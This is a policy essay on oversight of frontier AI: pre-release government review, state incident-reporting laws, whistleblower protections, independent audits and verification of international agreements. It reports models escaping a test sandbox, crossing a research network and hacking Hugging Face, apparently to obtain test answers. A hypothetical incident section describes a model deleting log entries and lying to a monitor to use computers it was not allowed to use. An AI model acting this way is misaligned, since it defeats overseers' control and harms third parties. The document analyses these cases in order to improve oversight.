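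A national commitment should therefore specify which kind of delay it seeks. If governments want time to find flaws and warn the people who must fix them, they can set a minimum period between finishing a model and releasing it. If they want AI to advance more slowly, they have to limit training or internal use as well. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That objection has less force against a pre-release review, because American companies could keep developing models during the review. They would not have to give up their technical lead over Chinese developers, which Amodei says is seldom more than six to 12 months.

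### Review under Executive Order 14409

The American government's main attempt to get time with models before release is the voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026, after Anthropic held back its Mythos model. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) describes the framework's 30-day limit as a compromise between the maximum of 90 days in an earlier draft and the 14 days that companies wanted. On METR's recent trend, models' time horizons grow by 77% in 90 days and 9% in 14. Fourteen days would leave little room for a test that takes one to two weeks, particularly if the results call for another test.

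The text of the order sets out this process:

1. Agencies including the Treasury, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) maintain the classified cyber test and use it to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that threshold. The NSA's director decides.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property that protect the developer.
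4. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners who will get early access.
5. The developer decides when to release the model. The order does not give the government authority to approve or block the launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out.

"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so giving officials the model for one afternoon would satisfy it. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* makes clear that the period ends when trusted partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer. If two weeks of partner access followed 30 days of government access, the public would get the model 44 days after the review began. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but very helpful for making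 a biological weapon would not meet it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an early version of this process before the framework was complete. For two weeks, the company limited the model to approved organisations. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the process was informal, with no published criteria or defined timelines. She thinks companies probably cooperated because resisting the government would have hurt them more than complying. They had reason to expect this, since an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days that summer.

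The gated release is good evidence that the government can influence the timing of a launch without a law, but much weaker evidence that the review made GPT-5.6 safer. To judge whether it did, outsiders would need to know what officials tested, what they found and whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

The finished framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The order disclaims compulsory licensing, but both descriptions can be accurate if companies believe that the government will punish those that decline a voluntary review. That belief could make the framework effective, though a company would have no rule to cite if officials asked for more than 30 days.

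### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that governments have good reason to examine models with advanced cyber capabilities before release. The dispute is about how much discretion officials should have. De Mooy proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions.

| Question | What De Mooy wants | What outsiders know |
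|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Unclassified categories of capability, standards of evidence and decision process | The NSA's director decides, using a classified cyber test |
| How long can a review last? | A maximum period, with release by default when it ends | Up to 30 days; no published rules on when the clock starts or who can extend it |
| Who gets early access? | Published criteria | Roughly 100 organisations had access in August; the criteria were unpublished |
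| How can a developer challenge a decision? | Written reasons, a path out of restriction and an appeal to another authority | No published procedure |
| What will the public learn, and when? | Annual figures on models, durations and outcomes, and prompt notice of restrictions | No requirement to disclose how officials assess models |

The hardest choice is whether a developer may release a model by default if the government hasn't finished its review after 30 days. Release by default would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely by never finishing the review. But it would also give the developer a reason to be slow with documents or technical help, since it could release the model on day 30 whether or not anyone had tested it properly. A better rule would start the 30 days only when the government has working access to the final version and the records it needs. Officials could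 then extend the review once, for a fixed period and with written reasons. De Mooy would allow longer restrictions if the government identified a legal power to impose them.

Any review should also end in one of a few defined outcomes. De Mooy suggests release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length while officials gather evidence, or restriction under a named law. Each would come with written reasons. With such a list, outsiders could have learned whether the two-week limit on GPT-5.6 was a condition of release or OpenAI's choice.

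De Mooy also wants developers to be able to predict, before training ends, whether the government will review their model. Published screening criteria based on compute or earlier test results would make this possible, and officials could run the classified test only on models that met the criteria. Some developers would prepare for reviews that never happened, but they would not discover a month before launch that they needed one.

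The list of approved organisations has commercial as well as security effects. A bank that receives a powerful model early can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have access, and it also gets a head start on competitors. Smaller firms, researchers and charities may lack the connections to get on the list, although some of them run systems that need protecting. Publishing the criteria for approval would at least let them apply.

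### How much needs to be secret

The government has good security reasons to keep parts of the process secret. Publishing the cyber test would let developers train their models around it, and might reveal which attacks worry the NSA most or which flaws in American systems remain unfixed. Companies would be less willing to hand over unreleased models if the results could reach competitors. Thieves could even learn whose weights were worth stealing from the news that a model had failed.

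Export controls are one model for deciding what officials publish and what they keep secret. De Mooy points out that the American government has for decades published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance levels that trigger its rules, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could similarly name the kinds of cyber capability that lead to a review without releasing the test questions.

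The duration and result of a review need less protection than its technical findings. Where immediate disclosure would help an attacker, the government could tell Congress at once and the public a few months later. Annual totals would be safer still. For example, the government could report that it reviewed 12 models in a year for an average of 19 days and asked for changes to three. Congress could then see whether reviews took place and whether they ever affected a release, while an attacker would learn almost nothing useful.

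Instead, the public appears to be getting less information. De Mooy cites reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, to stop publishing its assessments of models. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should not have to accept important AI outputs solely on trust in institutions. De Mooy would have the government notify an inspector general or Congress if reviewers failed to report, and let the scheme lapse without new legislation if they kept failing.

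### Testing by the UK's AI Security Institute

Britain has tested frontier models before release for longer than the United States, and more openly. Its AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, relies on companies' consent to test their models, as the American framework does. The institute is not a regulator and cannot stop a release.

In late 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them. The institutes tested the models' cyber and biological capabilities and their ability to write software and help develop AI. For Claude, they also tested how well its safeguards resisted attack. They published a joint report on each model, about four weeks after Claude's release and two weeks after o1's.

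Those reports answer more of De Mooy's question about publicity than anything the White House has released about GPT-5.6. Outside researchers could see which dangers the testers had considered and criticise their methods. The tests also covered more than cyber capabilities. But the institutes cautioned that their time and resources had been limited, and no rule guaranteed them a minimum number of days. A company could give them less time with its next model, or none, without breaking any law. The reports also came too late to help the public judge whether a release should go ahead.

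The secrecy of the American framework may now affect British testing too. One of Conner's open questions is whether the framework prevents companies from sharing covered models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to the models with the strongest cyber capabilities. If companies may share them only after the American review, British testers would have only the days left before release. The two governments could avoid this by starting their reviews on the same day and dividing the tests between them.

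## Company reports, government checks and independent audits

Government testers get access to a frontier model for a few weeks around its release, if the company agrees. The rest of the time, most of the evidence about whether a company is keeping its commitments comes from the company itself. It publishes some of this evidence, shares some only with officials, and keeps some internal. Three American states and the EU have set rules on what companies must disclose and to whom.

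| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | Published | Published | Published | Sent to the European Commission's AI Office; public summary only where needed |
| **Report on each new model** | Published by release day | Published by release day | Published before release | Sent to the AI Office; public summary only where needed |
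| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protection for safety staff | No provision | Protection and confidential channels | Signatories promise not to retaliate |
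| **Outside checks** | Company discloses how far it used them | Company discloses how far it used them | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the state laws share one template, with nearly the same definitions and thresholds. A gap in California's wording is therefore likely in the other two states' laws.

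### The evidence dilemma

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest argument for laws of this kind. It argues that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes so quickly. A legislature that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks.

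Reporting laws let governments act before conclusive evidence is available. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, these laws let them design their own safety practices but require them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use the results to write better laws later. The slogan for this approach, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for the state's governor before SB 53 passed.

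This is a good reason to start with reporting. Disclosure costs companies much less than meeting a technical standard, and a legislature can later repeal the requirement without having steered the technology in the wrong direction. Stricter rules would also require the evidence that reporting provides.

The argument works only if the reports contain evidence that could change a legislator's mind and somebody can check them. It could also justify waiting indefinitely, because there will always be another year's reports to collect. A legislature could guard against that by stating in advance which findings would lead it to consider stricter rules.

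Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step. They want California to build up its ability to evaluate models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the subject. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

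### Frameworks and model reports

A company's safety framework is the first evidence to reach the public. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must address, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally. But the bill sets no particular standard for what companies disclose, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Companies have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but a thin explanation can meet that requirement.

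New York's law is slightly more demanding. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires each large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two requirements as identical, and they may prove to be. But New York's new office can make rules, so it could define what "in detail" requires. No California agency has comparable power over the content of frameworks.

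In California and New York, a large developer must publish a report on each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It can wait until release to publish the report, which is too late for anyone outside to object. It can also comply by reporting that no outsiders took part. The duty applies only when the company makes a model available to others, so a model that only its own staff use never needs a public report.

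Companies can black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. That preserves evidence for a later investigation, but neither law assigns an official to compare the full version with the published one.

Large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A California company can choose a different "reasonable" schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services, but New York's office has to agree to the change. Both states require companies to summarise "any assessment", so a company that assessed little would have little to send. However, its framework must explain how it manages these risks, and officials could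 compare that explanation with the summaries it sends.

The EU code gives regulators more information and the public less. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. An American researcher can read OpenAI's framework and complain in public that the company has ignored it, which is much harder when the full document goes only to the AI Office. As Chan (2026) explains in a policy brief for the research centre GovAI, signatories also commit to describing how they intend a model to behave. Inspectors can compare this description with what the model does.

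Such a complaint produced the best-documented dispute over SB 53 so far. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that the law requires, in which it promised to assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it one of three risk tiers for each. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, then checked the documents that OpenAI published with three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the documents assigned any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026).

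OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, where customers learned that OpenAI considered the model very dangerous, but weak for loss of control, which the Midas Project found the older framework does not assess at all.

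The published record doesn't show whether OpenAI skipped the tier assessments or did them and left out the results, and outsiders have no right to ask. Either omission could breach the law, which requires a large developer to follow its own framework and summarise the results of assessments made under it. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by promising less. As the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan and Forlini, it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

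### Which incidents companies must report

An incident notice should reach officials faster than a published report and include information the company would rather not make public. But the company decides whether to send one, because it judges whether the event meets the legal definition of an incident.

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
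- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Under these definitions, if a foreign intelligence service copied a company's model weights, the company would not have to report the theft until somebody got hurt. New York's law uses the same four categories.

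The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face tested the definition within seven months of the law taking effect. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off to get accurate results. As KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face, apparently because it might hold the answers to the test.

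OpenAI did not have to report the incident to California. The state considered it below SB 53's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

KQED also cites the exclusion for safety tests, but that part of the explanation is less certain. The exclusion covers tests "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. If the models had deceived OpenAI to escape, the state could have argued that the exclusion did not apply, but it would still have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

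The public learned of the intrusion because Hugging Face, the victim, detected and stopped it and wrote about it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. If the models had broken into a company with weaker security, or damaged only OpenAI's own network, outsiders might never have known.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law, but by September he was arguing that the governor should not have vetoed a broader bill in 2024. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 before it passed, asked California in August to extend the law to cover monitoring models during training and testing.

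The EU code's reporting duty would probably have covered the hack. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A serious breach must be reported even if it injures nobody. A company might still dispute whether the duty applies to a model it has not yet put on the European market.

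### One incident in California and New York

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased model to help with its research. On Monday 1 March 2027 an engineer notices gaps in the model's activity logs. By 3 March the security team has established that the model deleted entries and gave false answers to a monitoring system to keep using computers it was not allowed to use. Nobody had set up a test to provoke this, and nobody is hurt. On 10 March a company committee concludes that the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

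New York gives the company 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident but does not define discovery.

| When the clock starts | Due in New York | Due in California |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, when the engineer sees the gaps | Too little is known for a reasonable belief | 16 March, on the strictest reading |
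| 3 March, when the team establishes what happened | 6 March | 18 March |
| 10 March, when the committee decides | 13 March, if the company may wait for its own decision | 25 March |

Under the most natural reading, New York receives notice on 6 March and California on 18 March. A company that wanted more time would argue for the bottom row. New York's wording leaves less room for this, because its reference to a reasonable belief seems intended to stop companies from postponing the deadline by delaying the decision.

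Both states ask for the same four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use. Neither requires the company to attach its logs. In California, the company submits the notice through a confidential online portal, which members of the public can also use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the portal. Officials must review the company's report and may pass it to other parts of government.

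The public has to wait much longer because both states exempt these notices from their public-records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor an annual report of anonymised, combined incident data. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. An incident in March 2027 would normally appear in the next report, in January 2028, when New York's first is also due. People could then learn, ten months after the event, that some company's model had deceived its monitors, but not which company or model.

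If the committee decides on 10 March that the model was only trying to finish a task and that no catastrophe could plausibly have followed, no notice is due in either state, so neither the 72-hour nor the 15-day deadline applies. Officials won't know that anything happened, so they will have no reason to ask questions. The committee may well be right, but only the company will have considered the evidence.

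Legislators had a reason to define incidents narrowly. If companies reported every odd thing a model did, a small office could miss the serious case among the trivial ones, and Singer and colleagues list sorting incident reports among the hard decisions California faces. But near misses are the best evidence available before a disaster, and a law that collects evidence mainly after people have died does little to resolve the evidence dilemma. Legislators could keep the fast, detailed notice for serious incidents and add a quarterly list with a line or two on every case in which a model left its test environment or evaded monitoring.

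California also has to make sure that it keeps receiving incident notices. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of the state's own, even if the federal rule doesn't require companies to send anything to California. This spares companies duplicate paperwork, but it could leave the state dependent on federal officials to learn of incidents at companies based there.

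### Whistleblowers

Employees can report information that their company has chosen not to report. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

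Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company has to update the person who made a report every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom a report accuses. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway.

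Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualifies for protection. "Illusion" is too strong, because safety staff did gain substantial rights and California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. But SB 53 does not protect an engineer who trains models and has no safety duties if they report a danger that breaks no law. After the Hugging Face hack, such an engineer would have had to argue that the incident violated another statute to be protected, since SB 53 did not require the company to report it. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside auditors.

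New York's final law has no whistleblower provisions (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Illinois's law includes them, along with confidential reporting channels (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). In January 2027, California's attorney general must start publishing anonymised annual figures on reports from staff, which will give the first official indication of whether people use the reporting system.

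Whistleblowing depends on someone noticing a problem and risking their career to report it. It becomes less likely to work as companies hand more of their research to AI agents, because fewer people watch the work as it happens.

### What investigators can find out

Officials can also ask for evidence that nobody has volunteered. SB 53 lets the attorney general sue, but it gives no state body the power to enter a company, test a model or demand the company's records on a routine basis. In the Hugging Face case, Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on his ordinary investigative powers. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

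Less than seven weeks later he sued the company, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to the complaint, the Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

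If those numbers are correct, the public had heard about no more than a third of the incidents. But the numbers come from one side of a lawsuit, and the other incidents may have been minor or similar to ones OpenAI had already described. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, including publishing technical and independent reports. He also objected that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has found.

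That objection strengthens the case for routine reporting. Investigators obtained OpenAI's figure because a victim had already exposed one incident. Nobody has a comparable figure for the other companies. A law requiring each of them to count its losses of control the same way would show whether OpenAI was unusual.

The European Commission has stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and this can include access to the source code. It can use these powers without waiting for an incident, but they have applied only since August 2026. Using them also requires staff who can test a frontier model, and governments struggle to hire such people at public-sector pay.

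### What an audit adds

Illinois has gone further than the other states by requiring annual outside audits of companies. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

An auditor checks whether a company keeps its commitments, such as running its tests on every covered model and acting on the results, whereas testers such as METR and the British institute try to find out what a model can do. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Illinois the auditor checks the developer's compliance. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily. An audit would still have been useful in the dispute over OpenAI's missing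 risk tiers, because an auditor could have asked to see the assessments.

The EU code relies on testing instead. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none suitable. The second exception accounts for the shortage of qualified evaluators, but it also gives companies less reason to help outside evaluators become established.

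### Who qualifies as an auditor

The White House accord commits six companies to outside assessments but doesn't specify who can do them. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai argues that two developers could meet that commitment with assessments of very different rigour, leaving customers and regulators unsure how much to trust either one. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so she would profit from a rule requiring accreditation, but her description of the gap is accurate.

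She wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, publish their methods, disclose commercial ties before starting work and have their quality independently reviewed. She also distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and records. An accountant might confirm that every required test took place without noticing that the tests were too easy. A machine-learning researcher who finds a serious flaw in a model might not think to ask whether the company had hidden earlier results.

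Accreditation would help customers compare auditors, but introducing it too early could do harm. Established assurance firms already have the certificates and staff to satisfy an accreditation body, while a small nonprofit that understands frontier models better may not. Regulators could require the audit team as a whole to have expertise in both assurance and frontier models, and let firms and nonprofits bid together.

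### Who pays

Under the accord and the Illinois law, the developer hires the auditor. An auditor that depends on a client for next year's fee has a reason to keep that client happy. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so losing one client could cost an auditor much of its business.

Pollution audits offer unusually good evidence on this problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors were paid from a central fund, and other inspectors re-measured some of their readings. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

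Having a second inspector re-measure a chimney costs less than having a second auditor repeat an examination of an AI company, so the system would not transfer unchanged, but the central fund could. New York already plans to charge large developers for its oversight office, according to MultiState. A state could collect audit fees the same way and choose the auditor itself. Companies would object that an auditor they had not chosen might be incompetent or leak secrets. Having the state choose from a short list of approved auditors would meet much of that objection.

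### What auditors need to see

An auditor who sees only the documents a company has selected can do little more than check them for errors. To check whether staff handle warnings properly, for example, an auditor needs the full log of warnings and the right to choose which to examine.

The number examined also matters. If the company mishandled a share *p* of its warnings and the auditor picks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding no problem is approximately:

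P(no problem found) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose staff mishandled 2% of several thousand warnings. An auditor who examines 60 warnings at random has a 30% chance of finding nothing wrong, and one who examines 150 has a 5% chance. These figures don't apply if the company picks the sample, because it can leave out the cases it knows went badly.

Some checks also require access to the model. OpenAI turned off its models' filters to measure their hacking ability, and an auditor who wanted to verify that measurement would need the same unfiltered version. This creates a security risk, because a thief who could not steal the model from the AI company might be able to steal it from the audit firm. The auditor should therefore do such work on the company's premises or in another secure facility. Companies have good reason to control where auditors work and what they take away, but much less reason to control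 which questions they ask.

Outside reviewers can get deep access, as METR did in 2026 when it reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR found gaps, and OpenAI then extended the monitoring. That review depended on OpenAI's consent, whereas SB 315 makes access a legal duty. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law sets requirements for access to information and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results.

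### Independence and publication

An auditor needs more than separate ownership to be independent. A firm that helped design a company's controls should not judge them, and Desai gives this as a reason to doubt a favourable report. The same applies to a firm that sells the company other services worth more than the audit, or whose staff hope to work at the company.

Companies are most likely to put pressure on an auditor who finds something serious. In Desai's example, an evaluator finds a grave security flaw in a model, and the developer disputes the finding or tries to narrow the audit's scope. A contract can make this harder by fixing the scope before the audit starts and requiring the auditor to list every access request the company refused. A regulator could also require a company that dismisses an auditor to explain why in writing and attach the auditor's own account.

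The public needs to see enough of an audit report to know what the audit covered. A company could truthfully announce that it had passed an independent cybersecurity audit, and customers might assume that the auditor had also examined its protections against biological misuse. Desai asks for reports that make their scope, limits and important findings clear. A full report can contain details that would help an attacker, so the regulator should receive the full report and the public should receive a summary written by the auditor. If the company writes or edits the summary, it regains control over what evidence the public sees. Anthropic's redactions to METR's review of its AI research had this effect.

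Timing limits what even a good annual audit can do. A company that releases a major model every two and a half months, as Anthropic did in early 2026, would release four or five between audits. An annual audit is better suited to a company's procedures, which change more slowly than its models. Some assessors are trying shorter intervals for models. Desai describes a new service from an American accountants' institute and a certification company that combines a standard examination of controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

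## Checking promises between states

A law or contract can give an auditor access to a company's records, but no legislature can give its inspectors access to a data centre in another country. A government that promises to limit its own developers therefore has to guess whether rival governments are doing the same, and may prefer not to make the promise.

For some dangers, that reluctance is reasonable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction if its developer failed to secure it. If only one state makes its developers take care, terrorists can use another state's system, and the careful state has weakened its own industry for little benefit. This argument has already affected policy. Lobbyists told the US Congress that strict safety rules would hand America's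 lead to China, and the Chinese government backed away from stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop was "the greatest threat to security".

Suppose that, compared with racing ahead, holding back leaves a state 10 points better off if its rival also holds back, and 20 points worse off if the rival secretly races. If *q* is the probability that the rival keeps its word, holding back pays on average when:

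10q − 20(1 − q) > 0

So *q* must exceed two-thirds. Inspections can raise *q* even between governments that still dislike each other, and can reveal a rival's cheating early enough for a state to change course.

Governments should still act alone where doing so puts them at little disadvantage. Protecting model weights from theft benefits a state whatever its rivals do, and a company can keep developing its next model during a 30-day review before release. States need verification mainly for promises that could leave them behind if rivals broke them, such as a cap on training.

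### The American and Chinese agreements of 2026

The United States and China reached understandings on AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026, but the published accounts of both summits contain no provision for checking compliance.

At the Washington summit in September, the United States and China agreed on the AI Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Neither government's wording, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), defines an incident. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the proposal discussed before the summit concerned AI incidents that threaten national security. Each government will know whether the other attends the talks and responds on the channel, but it cannot tell whether the other has had an incident and not reported it.

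When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they discussed military AI. In one interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the result in three ways. He said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. A missile-defence battery that fires automatically would break the first version but arguably not the third. More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). To check whether a person had approved a strike, an inspector would need to see a military's command records, which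 a government would be very reluctant to show a rival.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but does not list any. The promise ministers made at Seoul in 2024 to work on shared risk thresholds had no checks either.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, examines how the two countries could turn goals for governing AI into concrete, checkable claims. The goal "Humans stay in charge" is not yet concrete enough to check, but a claim such as "No data centre in either country has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations this year" would be.

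### Finding the chips

To check a claim like that, inspectors first have to know where the computing power is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers three verification goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that model evaluation results are authentic.

Large training runs need a great many chips. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes:

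10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could complete the run in 100 days with about 29,000 chips, whereas 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 29,000 chips would draw about 40 megawatts. The developer has to buy the chips, house them and connect them to the grid, which involves suppliers, builders and a power company.

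The simplest way to locate chips is for inspectors to visit the data centres that a state has declared, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately, because it requires access but no new technology.

But counting declared chips does not rule out undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart would look for those by tracking chips from the factory. They expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could compare the number produced with the number they had counted or seen destroyed. American export controls help by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. China's effort to build its own chip industry makes verification harder, because inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

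A more technical method would locate chips by having servers in known places send them signals and time their replies. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. This gives only a rough location, which a government may prefer to a visit. But each chip has to prove its identity with a secret key, and chips would probably need better protection against tampering before a rival state could rely on the result.

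### Accounting for what the chips did

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what the chips are doing. Under *compute accounting*, a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, and inspectors check the entries. If the entries are accurate and the unexplained chip-days are too few for a banned training run, the state has kept its promise.

The margin for error is small. A country with a million chips of the kind in the example has 365 million chip-days a year, and the banned run would use only 0.8% of that. Dean and Larsen expected a 6% error in a company's compute log, even with strong auditing. Across the whole country, an error of that size could hide seven such runs. A data centre with 29,000 chips is easy to find, but a state with a million chips could have legitimate reasons to own many data centres of that size.

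Inspectors can narrow the problem by focusing on chips that can train a large model together. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chip that answers users' questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 could have fast internal links and an external link that is fast enough for text but too slow for efficient training. Inspectors would need to examine the hardware but not the company's code.

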